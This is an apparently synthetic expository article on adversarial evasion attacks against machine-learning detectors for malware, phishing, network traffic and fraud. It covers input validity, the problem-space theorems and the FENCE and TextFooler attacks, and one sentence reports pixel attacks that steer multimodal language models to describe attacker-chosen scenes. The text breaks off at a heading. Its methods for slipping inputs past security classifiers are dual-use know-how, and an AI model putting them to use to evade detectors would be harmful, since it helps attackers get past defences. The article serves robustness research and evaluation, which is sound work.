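# Domain rules and general-purpose search in adversarial attacks: validity, reach and what each shows about a system

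## What makes an altered input valid

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model misjudge it. If the change is made when the trained model is in use, it is an evasion attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, and dates the first evasion attacks on spam filters to 2004. Image recognition later became the main testing ground, and images are unusually easy to alter because an attacker can slightly change almost any number in the file and still have a picture. But most arbitrary changes to the inputs of malware detectors, credit models, network monitors and phishing filters produce something that could not exist or that no longer does what the attacker needs.

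Attack designers take two main approaches. A rule-based attack makes only changes that a person has specified as safe for one field. General-purpose search uses only the model's outputs or gradients and a limit on how far the altered input can be from the original. It can be used in almost any field, but it often returns invalid inputs. How the two approaches compare depends on what "valid" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

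### A panda and a phishing page

The best-known image attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and worked out, for every pixel value, which direction of change would raise the model's error. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

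Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the cost that training tries to lower, and η the change the attacker adds. Goodfellow and his co-authors set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows that the picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon". Goodfellow and his co-authors explain that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes can add up to εmn, which is large with enough pixels even when a change of size ε is invisible.

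Newer models still have this problem. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, limited how much each pixel could change and got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a different scene that the attacker chose, with success rates of up to 97%.

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to collect passwords. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022) describes a detector that turns each page into 57 features, including the length of the address and the balance between internal and external links. The attacker suspects that long addresses and mostly external links count against a page. So the attacker uses a link shortener to cut the address from 52 characters to 14, and adds invisible links to internal pages that need not exist, which leaves the page looking the same to visitors.

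Suppose the attacker applied the panda recipe directly to the 57 numbers instead of editing the page. The result can describe a web page that cannot exist, as in an example from *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025). One yes-or-no feature records whether the page uses a "mailto" command, and the attack sets it to 0.5. In the same list, 100% of the links are empty, yet 20% of them point to other sites.

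Each pixel value in an image can be any whole number from 0 to 255, whatever its neighbours are, so every combination of values is a valid image. As Maxime Cordy of the University of Luxembourg put it in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications*, "any reasonably small perturbation of an image yields a valid image". The features of a web page or a loan, however, depend on each other because they all describe one object. These dependencies are called domain constraints, which are rules that every real input in the field obeys.

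Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, list several. A hostname is never longer than the address that contains it. On a loan, the monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. An attack that changes only the instalment, lowering it by 2% to 325, makes the record impossible because the instalment no longer matches the loan's other terms. In network data, packet counts similarly constrain byte counts, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out. *FraudBench* (2026) adds that financial transaction amounts must stay positive.

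Altering an input can make even a simple categorical feature invalid. Models usually store marital status, for example, as a set of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count such a set as invalid if it contains any value other than 0 or 1, if more than one column contains a 1, or if none does.

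If an image is changed only slightly, it is still an image and still looks like the same thing, so a distance limit can ensure both. It can't ensure either for tables, because a tiny change to a table can be impossible and a large one can be ordinary.

### From objects to numbers and back

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the vocabulary that most later work uses. The problem space, Z, contains the real objects a system receives, such as programs, web pages, sentences and network connections. The feature space, X, contains the lists of n numbers that the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into its list x, written φ(z) = x.

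Computing x from z is routine, but recovering z from x is usually impossible. This is the inverse-mapping problem. Suppose a detector records only the length of a page's address and the share of its links that leave the site. Countless pages have a 40-character address and 60% outgoing links, so these two values do not identify a single page. Other values match no page, such as an address length of zero. The mapping φ is therefore neither injective nor surjective. *REPLICANT* (2026), which studies malware detectors, similarly notes that feature extraction often loses information and cannot be reversed.

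An attacker can usually change an image's pixels directly, even when the model computes its own internal features. Every step from pixel to feature is smooth enough for calculus, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Software features come from parsing, counting and yes-or-no checks, which have no slope to follow.

Modifying a real object can also change features the attacker did not mean to change. If the ideal change in the feature space, δ*, includes adding a call to a certain system function, the attacker has to insert the call along with valid parameters and any libraries it depends on, and each of these may alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, η. The model's input is therefore x + δ* + η instead of x + δ*. The side effects follow no gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker generally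 cannot compute them beforehand. The same inserted code can produce different side effects in different programs. The attacker therefore needs some trial and error, although the same paper proves conditions under which a solution in the feature space guarantees a real one.

Yuan and colleagues object that this does not discredit all attacks on feature lists. An attacker with write access inside the detector, for instance on a compromised device that runs the phishing filter locally, can change the numbers directly and so does not face the inverse-mapping problem. The attacker can record the length of a 40-character address as 20. An attacker who can change the record after the system's own integrity checks could even enter a length of zero, and the model would process it.

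This argument seems logically sound, but it keeps the older results valid by changing the attacker from someone who writes a web page to someone who has already broken into the defence. A person with that much control could perhaps overwrite the verdict and ignore the model. Yuan and colleagues accept that such access is far harder to get, and their own standard attacker can change only the website.

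### Four requirements for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues say that the designer of a problem-space attack must specify four things. A harmless program that sorts a list of names can illustrate them.

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For the sorting program the rule might be that the attacker may add lines but never delete any.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what matters. The program must still return the names in alphabetical order.
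- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. A hundred functions with random names and no purpose would fail here, even if the sorting still worked perfectly.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that routine clean-up before the model's turn does not undo the change. If the alteration sits in a function that nothing ever calls, a tool that strips dead code will remove it.

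The attacker looks for a sequence T of available transformations that minimizes f(φ(T(z))). Here f is the model's highest score for any class other than the attacker's target class, minus its score for the target class, so a negative value means success. The remaining requirements restrict the choice of T. Robustness, for example, requires that T(z) stay unchanged under every preprocessing step A that the attacker expects, so A(T(z)) = T(z).

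Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. An attack that uses only the available transformations meets that requirement by design, and a researcher can test whether the changes survive clean-up tools by running them. Checking plausibility often requires human judges. Preserved semantics is even harder to check, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

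No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same, because it would also solve the halting problem. For any program P with a fixed input, we can write two small programs. Program A runs P on that input, discards whatever P prints, and then prints "done". Program B prints "done" straight away. A and B behave the same exactly when P eventually stops, so a perfect equivalence checker could tell whether P stops, whatever P is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Particular pairs of programs can still be proved equivalent, often easily.

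Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define two objects as equivalent relative to a test suite if every test gives the same result for both. This is workable, but it guarantees only the behaviour that the suite tests. An altered sorting program that misplaces accented names will pass any suite that contains no such names. The alternative is to preserve semantics by construction, using only transformations that the rule writer has judged harmless in advance. Validity then depends on that judgement rather than on tests.

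### Numbers, objects and meaning

Much confusion in this literature comes from conflating three properties of an altered input. The input may obey the numerical constraints. It may be buildable, meaning that the attacker could produce a real object with those features. It may also have semantic integrity, which means it keeps the original meaning or function. For security purposes, a valid input must be buildable and have semantic integrity.

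Papers often call an example "feasible" when it has only passed the numerical check, as Simonetto and colleagues do. They correctly note that any list of feature values computed from a real object satisfies the field's constraints by construction. But whether a list that satisfies the written constraints could come from a real object depends on whether those constraints are complete.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages to match altered lists of page features. Their system had learned constraints from data and adjusted each altered list until it complied. The researchers then tried to edit each page's address and HTML by hand to match its list, and for some lists they could not. The learned constraints included coarse facts, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relationships between the different proportions of links.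 A list could therefore satisfy every constraint the system had learned and still describe a page that was impossible to write.

A list can also describe a page that exists somewhere but that this particular attacker cannot make. Some phishing detectors use records held by third parties, such as domain-name servers, and Yuan and colleagues point out that editing a web page does not change those records. For network data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* similarly recommends separating the features the attacker controls from those determined by other features or by the protocol.

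An altered input that is possible to build can still be invalid if the change alters its meaning. If a phisher changes "go0gle.com" to "google.com", the result is a real address with consistent features, but it belongs to Google, so the detector would be right to let it through. Yuan and colleagues rule the change out for this reason. Similarly, if an attacker deletes "not" from "the film was not good", the new sentence is good English, but a classifier that now labels the review positive is correct.

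Each field has its own test for whether an altered input keeps its meaning. Altered malware must still do its damage, and an altered phishing page must still deceive its visitor. An altered sentence must still mean the same thing to a reader, a requirement that no list of numerical constraints captures.

### Reach and access

In one of the word's two senses, a "general" attack is one with wide reach across fields, meaning that it can run in many of them. Methods that edit real objects have little reach. Ben-Tov and colleagues observe that researchers keep building new ones for each field, even when attacks for closely related fields already exist. Methods that work on lists of numbers can run in more fields, since almost any system converts its inputs to numbers at some point.

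An attack's reach within a field is the share of all valid inputs that it explores. An attack that may only add hidden links to a page covers few of the ways a phisher could rewrite it, since it never tries a new layout or different wording. A method can have wide reach across fields but little within each, or the reverse. A search that runs in fifty fields has not explored any of them well if most of the inputs it tries are invalid.

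Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know which features the system uses but not the model's parameters.

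More access to a system does not make an altered input more valid. Perfect knowledge of the gradient lets an attacker work out which numbers to change, but not whether a page with those numbers exists. Real attackers don't seem to need the gradient. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which phishers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

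## What an attack's success or failure proves

Researchers usually report an attack's raw success rate, the share of inputs on which it fooled the model, whether or not the altered inputs were valid. A defender needs to know the share of inputs for which a valid evasion exists. How the two rates compare depends on which alterations the attack may try and how thoroughly it searches them.

### Permitted sets that are too small or too large

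For a given input, such as a malicious program that a detector catches, let V be the set of all valid variants. A variant is valid if it could exist and still do what the attacker needs. Let E be the set of altered versions, possible or not, that the detector gets wrong. The program is vulnerable if V and E overlap. Nobody has a full list of V, so an attack searches a permitted set P instead. An exhaustive search of P succeeds whenever P and E overlap.

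A permitted set P is sound if it lies inside V. Anything in both P and E is then also in V, so every success reveals a real vulnerability. A failure shows only that any evasions lie in the part of V outside P. The measured success rate can't exceed the true rate, but it can be lower.

A permitted set P is complete if it contains all of V. If an exhaustive search of P finds no evasion, V contains none either, so the failure proves that no valid evasion exists. A success does not prove that one exists, because the evasion found may lie outside V. The measured success rate can therefore match or exceed the true rate but never fall below it. Suppose 40 out of 100 malicious files have a valid evasion. Exhaustive search will find evasions for at most 40 files if the permitted sets are sound, and for at least 40 if they are complete.

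Ben-Tov and colleagues observe that a list of constraints that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound, so it is easy to get either of these properties without the other. They estimate both properties from data and define them only by whether a row of numbers could belong to the field. This is a weaker requirement than membership of V, because a phishing page that an attack has made harmless still belongs to the field.

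Many attacks are neither sound (allowing only valid variants) nor complete (allowing every valid variant). A rule-based attack is meant to be sound, but a mistaken rule can let invalid variants through. General-purpose search ignores the field's rules, so it can also allow invalid variants, and its distance limit can exclude valid ones that are far from the original. Even an exhaustive search of the variants such an attack allows can therefore give a success rate that is too high or too low.

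### A worked example with network traffic

Suppose a network monitor records three numbers for each computer: the total bytes it sends (a), the number of connections (b) and the bytes per connection (c). All real traffic obeys a = bc. The detector computes

s = a/100 − c/20

and raises an alarm when s is above 0. An attacker is sending 1,000 bytes of stolen data out of a company over 10 connections of 100 bytes each. The record is (1000, 10, 100), which scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the alarm sounds. A valid variant has to obey a = bc and still carry the 1,000 bytes.

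General-purpose search lowers the total to 400 bytes and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The result, (400, 10, 100), scores −1 and escapes detection, but no traffic could produce it, because ten connections of 100 bytes carry 1,000 bytes.

A rule-based attack might instead pad each connection with junk, raising c and recomputing a. Every record it produces is valid, so its permitted set is sound. But with b fixed at 10, a equals 10c, and the score becomes 10c/100 − c/20 = c/20. This is positive for every possible c and rises with padding, so the attack fails however long it runs.

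The detector is also weak against valid traffic, though a tester might conclude otherwise from these two results. The attacker can send the same 1,000 bytes over four connections of 250 bytes each. The record (1000, 4, 250) is valid and scores 10 − 12.5 = −2.5.

| Record (a, b, c) | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| (1000, 10, 100) | 5 | The original traffic |
| (400, 10, 100) | −1 | Impossible, since 10 × 100 is not 400 |
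| (1500, 10, 150) | 7.5 | Valid padding, which triggers the alarm |
| (400, 4, 100) | −1 | Possible, but leaves 600 bytes of the data behind |
| (1000, 4, 250) | −2.5 | Valid, and escapes |

Substituting the constraint a = bc into the formula exposes the weakness. It gives s = c(b − 5)/100, which is above 0 exactly when b is greater than 5, so on real traffic the detector only checks whether there are more than five connections. Neither attack exposed this because neither changed the number of connections.

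A distance limit can make the problem worse. Suppose the search may change each number by up to 60%, which is how much the impossible record changes the total. A valid evasion must use five or fewer connections, and under this limit each can carry at most 160 bytes, for a total of at most 800. The limit therefore allows the impossible evasion and excludes every valid one.

### How large the overstatement can be

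Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often general-purpose search produces results that break domain rules. They ran seven standard attacks on malicious records from NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections, and filtered out invalid results. A valid record had to have 0 or 1 in each yes-or-no field, a single protocol, and service and connection flags that suited that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. For most attacks, filtering cut the measured harm to the classifier by 52% to 99.8%.

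The filtered figure is closer to a valid success rate, which is the share of inputs for which an attack produces a result that fools the model and passes a stated validity test. The figure's accuracy depends on that test. The published filter checks categories but not arithmetic between counts, so it would pass a record like (400, 10, 100) if the categories agreed.

Grini and colleagues conclude from the drop that domain constraints make the models more robust. Filtering alone doesn't show this, because attacks that never tried to obey the rules may have missed valid evasions. In the traffic example, filtering the general search's results would leave no successes, even though four connections are enough to escape.

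A permitted set that is too large also makes evasion look too easy, because the easiest evasion in it can't be harder than the easiest one in a smaller set inside it. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on a detector of automated Twitter accounts in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*. They took 41 bot accounts that the detector had caught and drew the attacker's options as a graph, in which each node is a version of the account and each link is one change, such as moving the number of tweets into the next of 20 ranges.

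They searched the graph with A*, a standard algorithm that extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first evasion A* returns is the lowest-cost one in the graph. They used an estimate that assumes the attacker can change every feature by any fraction. It can't be too high, because this continuous space contains every account in the graph. The space was therefore useful for guiding the search, even though it permits too many changes to be a reliable measure of security.

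On average, an attacker needed 2.2 changes to escape detection, or 3.9 to make the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human. The continuous measure understated the effort needed to evade detection in the graph by a factor of up to 26, and by up to 486 for the high-confidence attack.

The guarantee covers only the graph, and Kulynych and colleagues assume that every chain of changes gives a feasible account. That assumption may not hold, because each step changes only one feature. A chain could apparently add an app to the list of apps an account uses without raising the separate count of apps. If some of the lowest-cost evasions are impossible for this reason, the true cost of evasion is higher still.

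### Searches that stop early

A* with a suitable estimate is as good as an exhaustive search, but most attacks try only a small part of P, so they miss some of the evasions in it. If P is sound, the measured rate is still a lower limit on the true rate, though a looser one. If P is complete but not sound, the measured rate is neither a lower nor an upper limit, because invalid successes raise it and missed evasions lower it.

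A failed search of this kind proves nothing, even if P is sound and complete, because the attack may not have tried the version that evades the system. One success proves a vulnerability, provided that someone has checked that the altered input is valid. The input then belongs to both V and E, however the attack found it and however badly P was defined.

Research on images shows how much the quality of the search matters, because a change there usually counts as valid if it stays within a distance limit. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Checking every change is generally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so in practice researchers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks, which gives an upper limit on the true value. *RobustBench*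 (2020), a public ranking of image models, warns that a poorly chosen step size or number of steps can make a model look more robust than it is.

Even the choice of software can greatly change an attack's results. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how closely they matched the best results any tested attack achieved on the same model. An attack called APGD scored 90.9% on small photographs when they ran it from one library and 26% from another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts. A tester who used the weaker version could easily have mistaken the attack's weakness for the model's robustness.

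For some models, researchers can rule out a weak search as the reason an attack failed. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested network detectors built from decision trees, which change their answer only when a feature crosses a threshold. A simple search that moved each feature up or down by the full allowed amount could miss a useful range in between, so Zaro added a search that read the thresholds from the trees and tried values on either side of them. On the same traffic, a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, detected 99.8% of attacks under the simple search and 99.7% under the new one. An exact search, which solves evasion completely as an optimisation problem, confirmed that the tree models were this robust.

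This result holds only inside the permitted set, in which the attacker could change 42 of the 82 features and at most roughly double the value of a typical one. When Zaro left whole families of attack out of the training data, the same kind of forest detected an average of 76.2% of the attacks from the missing family, and XGBoost, another tree-based model, detected 40.2%. So a detector can resist every small change to known kinds of attack and still miss many attacks of a new kind.

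### When a result on numbers carries over to real objects

General-purpose search usually works on feature lists, while V consists of real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems that connect feature lists to real objects, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, keep the conditions from both. Γ stands for all the requirements on a real altered object, Ω stands for the constraints on changes to its feature list, and ⊨ means "obeys". As before, z is the original object, φ(z) = x is its feature list, T is a sequence of transformations, and f is below 0 when the attack succeeds.

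Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition. A real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature list exists:

if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ has δ ⊨ Ω and f(x + δ) < 0.

Suppose T succeeds on the real object z, and let δ = φ(T(z)) − x be the change it causes in the features. This change satisfies Ω because Γ is at least as strict as Ω, and it fools the model because x + δ is the same input the model receives from T(z). So δ is a successful attack on the feature list.

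The theorem is most useful for ruling out attacks. If no change that obeys Ω fools the model, no real attack exists. This holds only if Ω is complete, meaning that it allows the feature changes of every valid object. A tester who adds a distance limit that real attackers can exceed loses the guarantee. The tester must also show that no solution exists, which a failed gradient search does not do.

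Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if some δ* ⊨ Ω has f(x + δ*) < 0 and, in addition,

for every δ ⊨ Ω, some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

Under the added condition, the attacker can build a valid object for every change that Ω permits, with feature values that match the change exactly. Ω is then sound, so any attack that succeeds on the feature values also succeeds with a real object. Strictly, a real attack needs a valid object only for δ*, the one change it uses. Pierazzi and colleagues require one for every permitted change because an attacker may not know a transformation that produces δ* in particular.

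The proof describes an attacker who knows transformations that change one feature by any amount without changing the others. This is possible with image pixels, but not when features depend on each other. For example, an attacker cannot change the total bytes in a traffic record without also changing the number of connections or their size. The theorem's stated condition can still hold for traffic, provided that Ω includes a = bc (total bytes equal the number of connections times their size) and the other limits on valid records, and that the attacker can group the bytes at will.

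Corollary 2.1 covers attackers who have this control over only some features. They can search only those features, where they know every change to the numbers has a real counterpart. Suppose the traffic record also contained the waiting time between connections, and the attacker could set it freely without affecting a, b or c. Any success from varying the waiting time alone would be real, but a failure would not show whether regrouping the bytes could succeed.

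In most fields, the added condition of Theorem 2 fails because changes to real objects cause side-effect features η. In the traffic example, the general search found δ* = (−600, 0, 0), which lowers the total by 600 and changes nothing else. If the attacker gets that drop by sending less over each of the ten connections, c falls from 100 to 40, so η = (0, 0, −60). The record becomes (400, 10, 40), which scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the side effect sets off the alarm again. If the attacker drops six connections instead, η = (0, −6, 0) and the score stays at −1. Both versions leave 600 bytes unsent, so neither is a valid evasion.

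Pierazzi and colleagues compare the side effects, η, to a projection, in which an optimiser moves a forbidden point back into the allowed region. If an attack has found the best possible score under Ω, a real object can match that score but not beat it, because real objects are only some of the points that Ω allows. If an attack stops just past the decision boundary, the side effects can push the object back across it or further past it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that, with network traffic, the best object an attacker can build may not even resemble the target list.

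*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial networks, uses this theory to explain why success rates on feature lists systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. Overestimation is common, but the theorems guarantee it only if Ω is complete and the search is exhaustive, conditions that attacks don't usually meet. In the traffic example, the 60% distance limit excluded every valid evasion, and a weak search within that limit could easily have made the detector look safe.

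### Inputs with no valid evasion

Some inputs may have no valid evasion. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) formalises this for malware. It defines a program's feasible evasion set as all the variants that still work as intended and that the detector classifies as harmless. If the detector recognises every working variant as malware, the set is empty, and any attack that preserves the program's function must fail.

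Suppose the network in the traffic detector example also allows at most 150 bytes per connection. Carrying 1,000 bytes then takes at least seven connections, and c(b − 5)/100 is above 0 for every valid record. General-purpose search will still report (400, 10, 100) as an evasion. Rule-based attacks will fail, but a tester can't tell from those failures whether the detector is safe or the rules are too narrow. The tester can tell from the formula, because it covers every valid record. This is Theorem 1 used in reverse.

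Some detectors have this kind of guarantee by design. If a detector is monotonic, adding content to a program never lowers its score, so an attacker who can only add content cannot get a detected program past it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on this property.

Rullo also argues that even if an evasion exists, no fixed number of steps guarantees that an attack will find it for every program and detector. If the permitted set is finite, trying every option would eventually work, but it can take too long to be practical. An attack allowed to append any 1,000 bytes to a file has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ options, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

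Real attacks on the same system can fail at very different rates. Rullo used eleven attacks to try to make 285 malicious Windows programs evade MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. One attack, which edits selected fields in the file's headers, failed on 99% of the programs, so a tester who had only that attack would have thought MalConv almost unbreakable. Another, which inserts content from harmless files in front of a section of the program, failed on only 3.5%. All eleven attacks failed on the same 1.7% of programs, or about five.

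The successes need some caution too, because Rullo wanted the altered programs as training data and didn't run them to check that they still worked. The five or so that survived the attacks may have no valid evasion, or a twelfth attack or a longer search might find one.

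## Attacks built from hand-written domain rules

The padding attack in the traffic example followed one rule, which was to add junk to each connection and recompute the total. Published rule-based attacks follow many more rules, most of which apply to only one kind of data. FENCE, for network traffic, and TextFooler, for text, are two well-documented examples of how much a person has to write before such an attack can run.

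### FENCE

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) describes an attack on neural networks whose input features depend on each other. Before the attack starts, someone sorts the dependent features into families, which are sets of features that have to change together. An example is the total, smallest and largest number of bytes that a computer sends per connection on one port. (A port is a number that identifies a service, such as 443 for secure web traffic.) Each family has a representative, the feature the attack changes first.

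The attack starts from a record that the detector marks as malicious and repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the detector's "malicious" score for every feature the attacker may change, and find the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature has no family, move it in the direction that lowers the score.
3. If it has a family, move the family's representative instead, and recompute the other members with functions written for that family.
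4. If the record is now further from the original than the limit allows, shrink the change until it fits.
5. Stop when the detector calls the record benign, or when the allowed number of rounds runs out.

A last function turns a successful record back into raw data, such as entries in a connection log.

Unlike general-purpose search, FENCE recomputes related features when it changes a record. Suppose a computer has made ten connections on port 443, each carrying between 300 and 800 bytes, for a total of 5,000. The attack adds two connections of 2,000 bytes each. The total becomes 9,000, the largest value becomes 2,000 and the smallest stays at 300. If the attack had raised only the total, the record would show ten connections of at most 800 bytes carrying 9,000 bytes, which is impossible because they could carry at most 8,000.

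Chernikova and Oprea tested this on a detector of botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control). The detector used 756 features that summarised a minute of traffic on 17 ports. The attack could change 432 of them, but only by adding traffic, so that the existing malicious connections would keep working. With the distance limit at 16, the attack evaded detection for 99% of the 397 malicious records the detector had caught. Two simpler versions that chose features at random did poorly. One typical evasion needed 12 extra connections on port 443, and such a connection was logged as 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each.

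Their other test was on a detector of malicious websites, for which they had only the features, not the web traffic the features were extracted from. They could check that an altered record obeyed their equations, such as the shares of different content types adding up to 1, but they couldn't turn the record back into traffic to confirm that such traffic could exist.

### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that replaces words in a text until a classifier's prediction changes. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradient.

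TextFooler first measures the influence of each word by deleting it. If a classifier scores a film review 0.9 for "negative", and 0.6 without the word "contrived", that word's influence is 0.3. When a deletion changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks such words higher. The attack skips common function words like "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

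The attack then takes the most influential word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a published set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. This set was tuned for finding synonyms. A candidate's vector must have a similarity above 0.7 to the original word's vector, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and the two words must be the same part of speech. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares the whole new text with the old one, and the attack discards any candidate that scores below a threshold.

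If any of the remaining candidates reverses the classifier's prediction, the attack picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In one review, the attack reversed the prediction by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

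Jin and colleagues tried the attack on BERT, a leading language model at the time. Its accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed. Much of this drop was due to the ranking. When they replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The sentence check makes the attack less successful but keeps the altered text closer to the original meaning. Without the check, accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, and the attack changed "very expressive" animated faces to "very diction". With the check, they became "very affective", which is better but still odd. The check also allowed "melrose spot" to replace "melrose place", although Melrose Place is a television series. Jin and colleagues list other errors, such as a man who "testify the ransom money" where the original said "shows". Human audits of synonym attacks measure how common such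 errors are.

### Moving the rules to medical billing

Both attacks have parts that would work in other fields. FENCE has ready-made functions that keep a value in a range, a ratio between two limits, or a total consistent with its average. Chernikova and Oprea used them for both traffic and websites. TextFooler's loop of ranking and replacing could run on any sequence of items if someone supplies the replacements.

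The contents of the rules are much harder to reuse. Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag suspicious medical claims, and a tester wants to know whether a dishonest biller could get a flagged claim past it. A claim lists diagnosis and procedure codes, dates, units and charges. The table shows what people wrote or chose for the two attacks and what the tester would need instead.

| Part of the attack | FENCE on botnet traffic | TextFooler | Needed for medical claims |
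|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | Sent traffic on 17 ports, by addition only | Any word outside a list of function words | The codes, units and dates that a biller controls |
| What must change together | One family of features per port | Nothing, since each word changes alone | Units, prices, line charges and the claim total |
| Where new values come from | Ranges seen in the training data | The 50 nearest words in a set of vectors | A list of codes that could plausibly replace each other |
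| Thresholds | Distance limit, packets of at most 1,500 bytes, number of connections added | Word similarity above 0.7, minimum sentence similarity | New limits, set by looking at real claims |
| Test of the result | Conversion back into log entries | Part-of-speech tagger, sentence encoder, human ratings of a sample | The insurer's format checks and the opinion of a clinical coder |

Some rules written for other domains would do harm if a tester kept them for medical claims. Adding network traffic is fairly safe because the original connections carry on as before, but adding a line to a claim raises the bill and may contradict the diagnosis. Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide, since a 20-minute consultation and a 30-minute one mean nearly the same thing but have different prices.

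Jin and colleagues found a similar problem within English, where a synonym rule that is acceptable for one task can produce invalid inputs for another. Changing "kid" to "girl" in a film review rarely affects whether the review is positive. But the same change can alter the correct answer when a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

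In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) likewise needed a separate list of features for each of five public datasets of network traffic. Li sorted each dataset's features into three groups: those the sender sets directly, such as the number of packets sent; statistics the sender can only influence through sustained behaviour; and features the other computer or the network determines. The sender directly sets 20 of 41 features in one dataset and 27 of 83 in another.

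### Design, expertise and running time

People who call rule-based attacks resource-intensive can mean different things. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) separates the resources needed to design an attack from those needed to apply it and from its running time.

Designing a real attack means finding edits that meet Pierazzi and colleagues' four requirements, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of experimentation. When they chose fields for their own study, they found few with realistic attacks, and fewer still with public code. For botnet detection, they knew of no attack that edits real traffic, so they used FENCE. Ben-Tov and colleagues go further and say that no generic technique can generate attacks on real objects across fields.

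A tester needs expert knowledge even when the attack already exists. Dyrmishi and colleagues considered adapting a general framework to new fields by writing the constraints themselves. They explain that this takes either detailed documentation of the features, which often leaves out the constraints, or rare expertise that they might not have. Several of them had built such a framework, so if they found it hard to write constraints for an unfamiliar dataset, an ordinary engineer at an insurer will probably find it harder.

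Some fields also need special equipment to test attacks. Attacks on malware detectors edit a program in ways that the attacks' designers expect to leave its behaviour intact. Testers have to run the edited programs in an isolated virtual machine, or they risk infecting their own systems.

Running time matters less to an attacker than to a defender. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured about 0.7 seconds per example for TextFooler, 0.95 for FENCE and 45 for an attack on Windows malware detectors. The realistic attacks were 3.8 to 22,650 times slower than the unrealistic ones in their comparisons. A criminal who needs one working file can wait 45 seconds, but a defender who wants 100,000 altered programs to train on would need about 52 days on one machine.

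The number of queries may matter more than running time to an attacker who can only send inputs to someone else's system. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to attack BERT on film reviews of about 20 words, and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. A service that limits or charges for queries could make the longer attacks impractical without making the model more robust.

A tester who moves a rule-based attack to a new field needs new expert knowledge and often has to redo much of the design. Faster hardware shortens the running time but doesn't reduce this work.

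### Valid changes that the rules leave out

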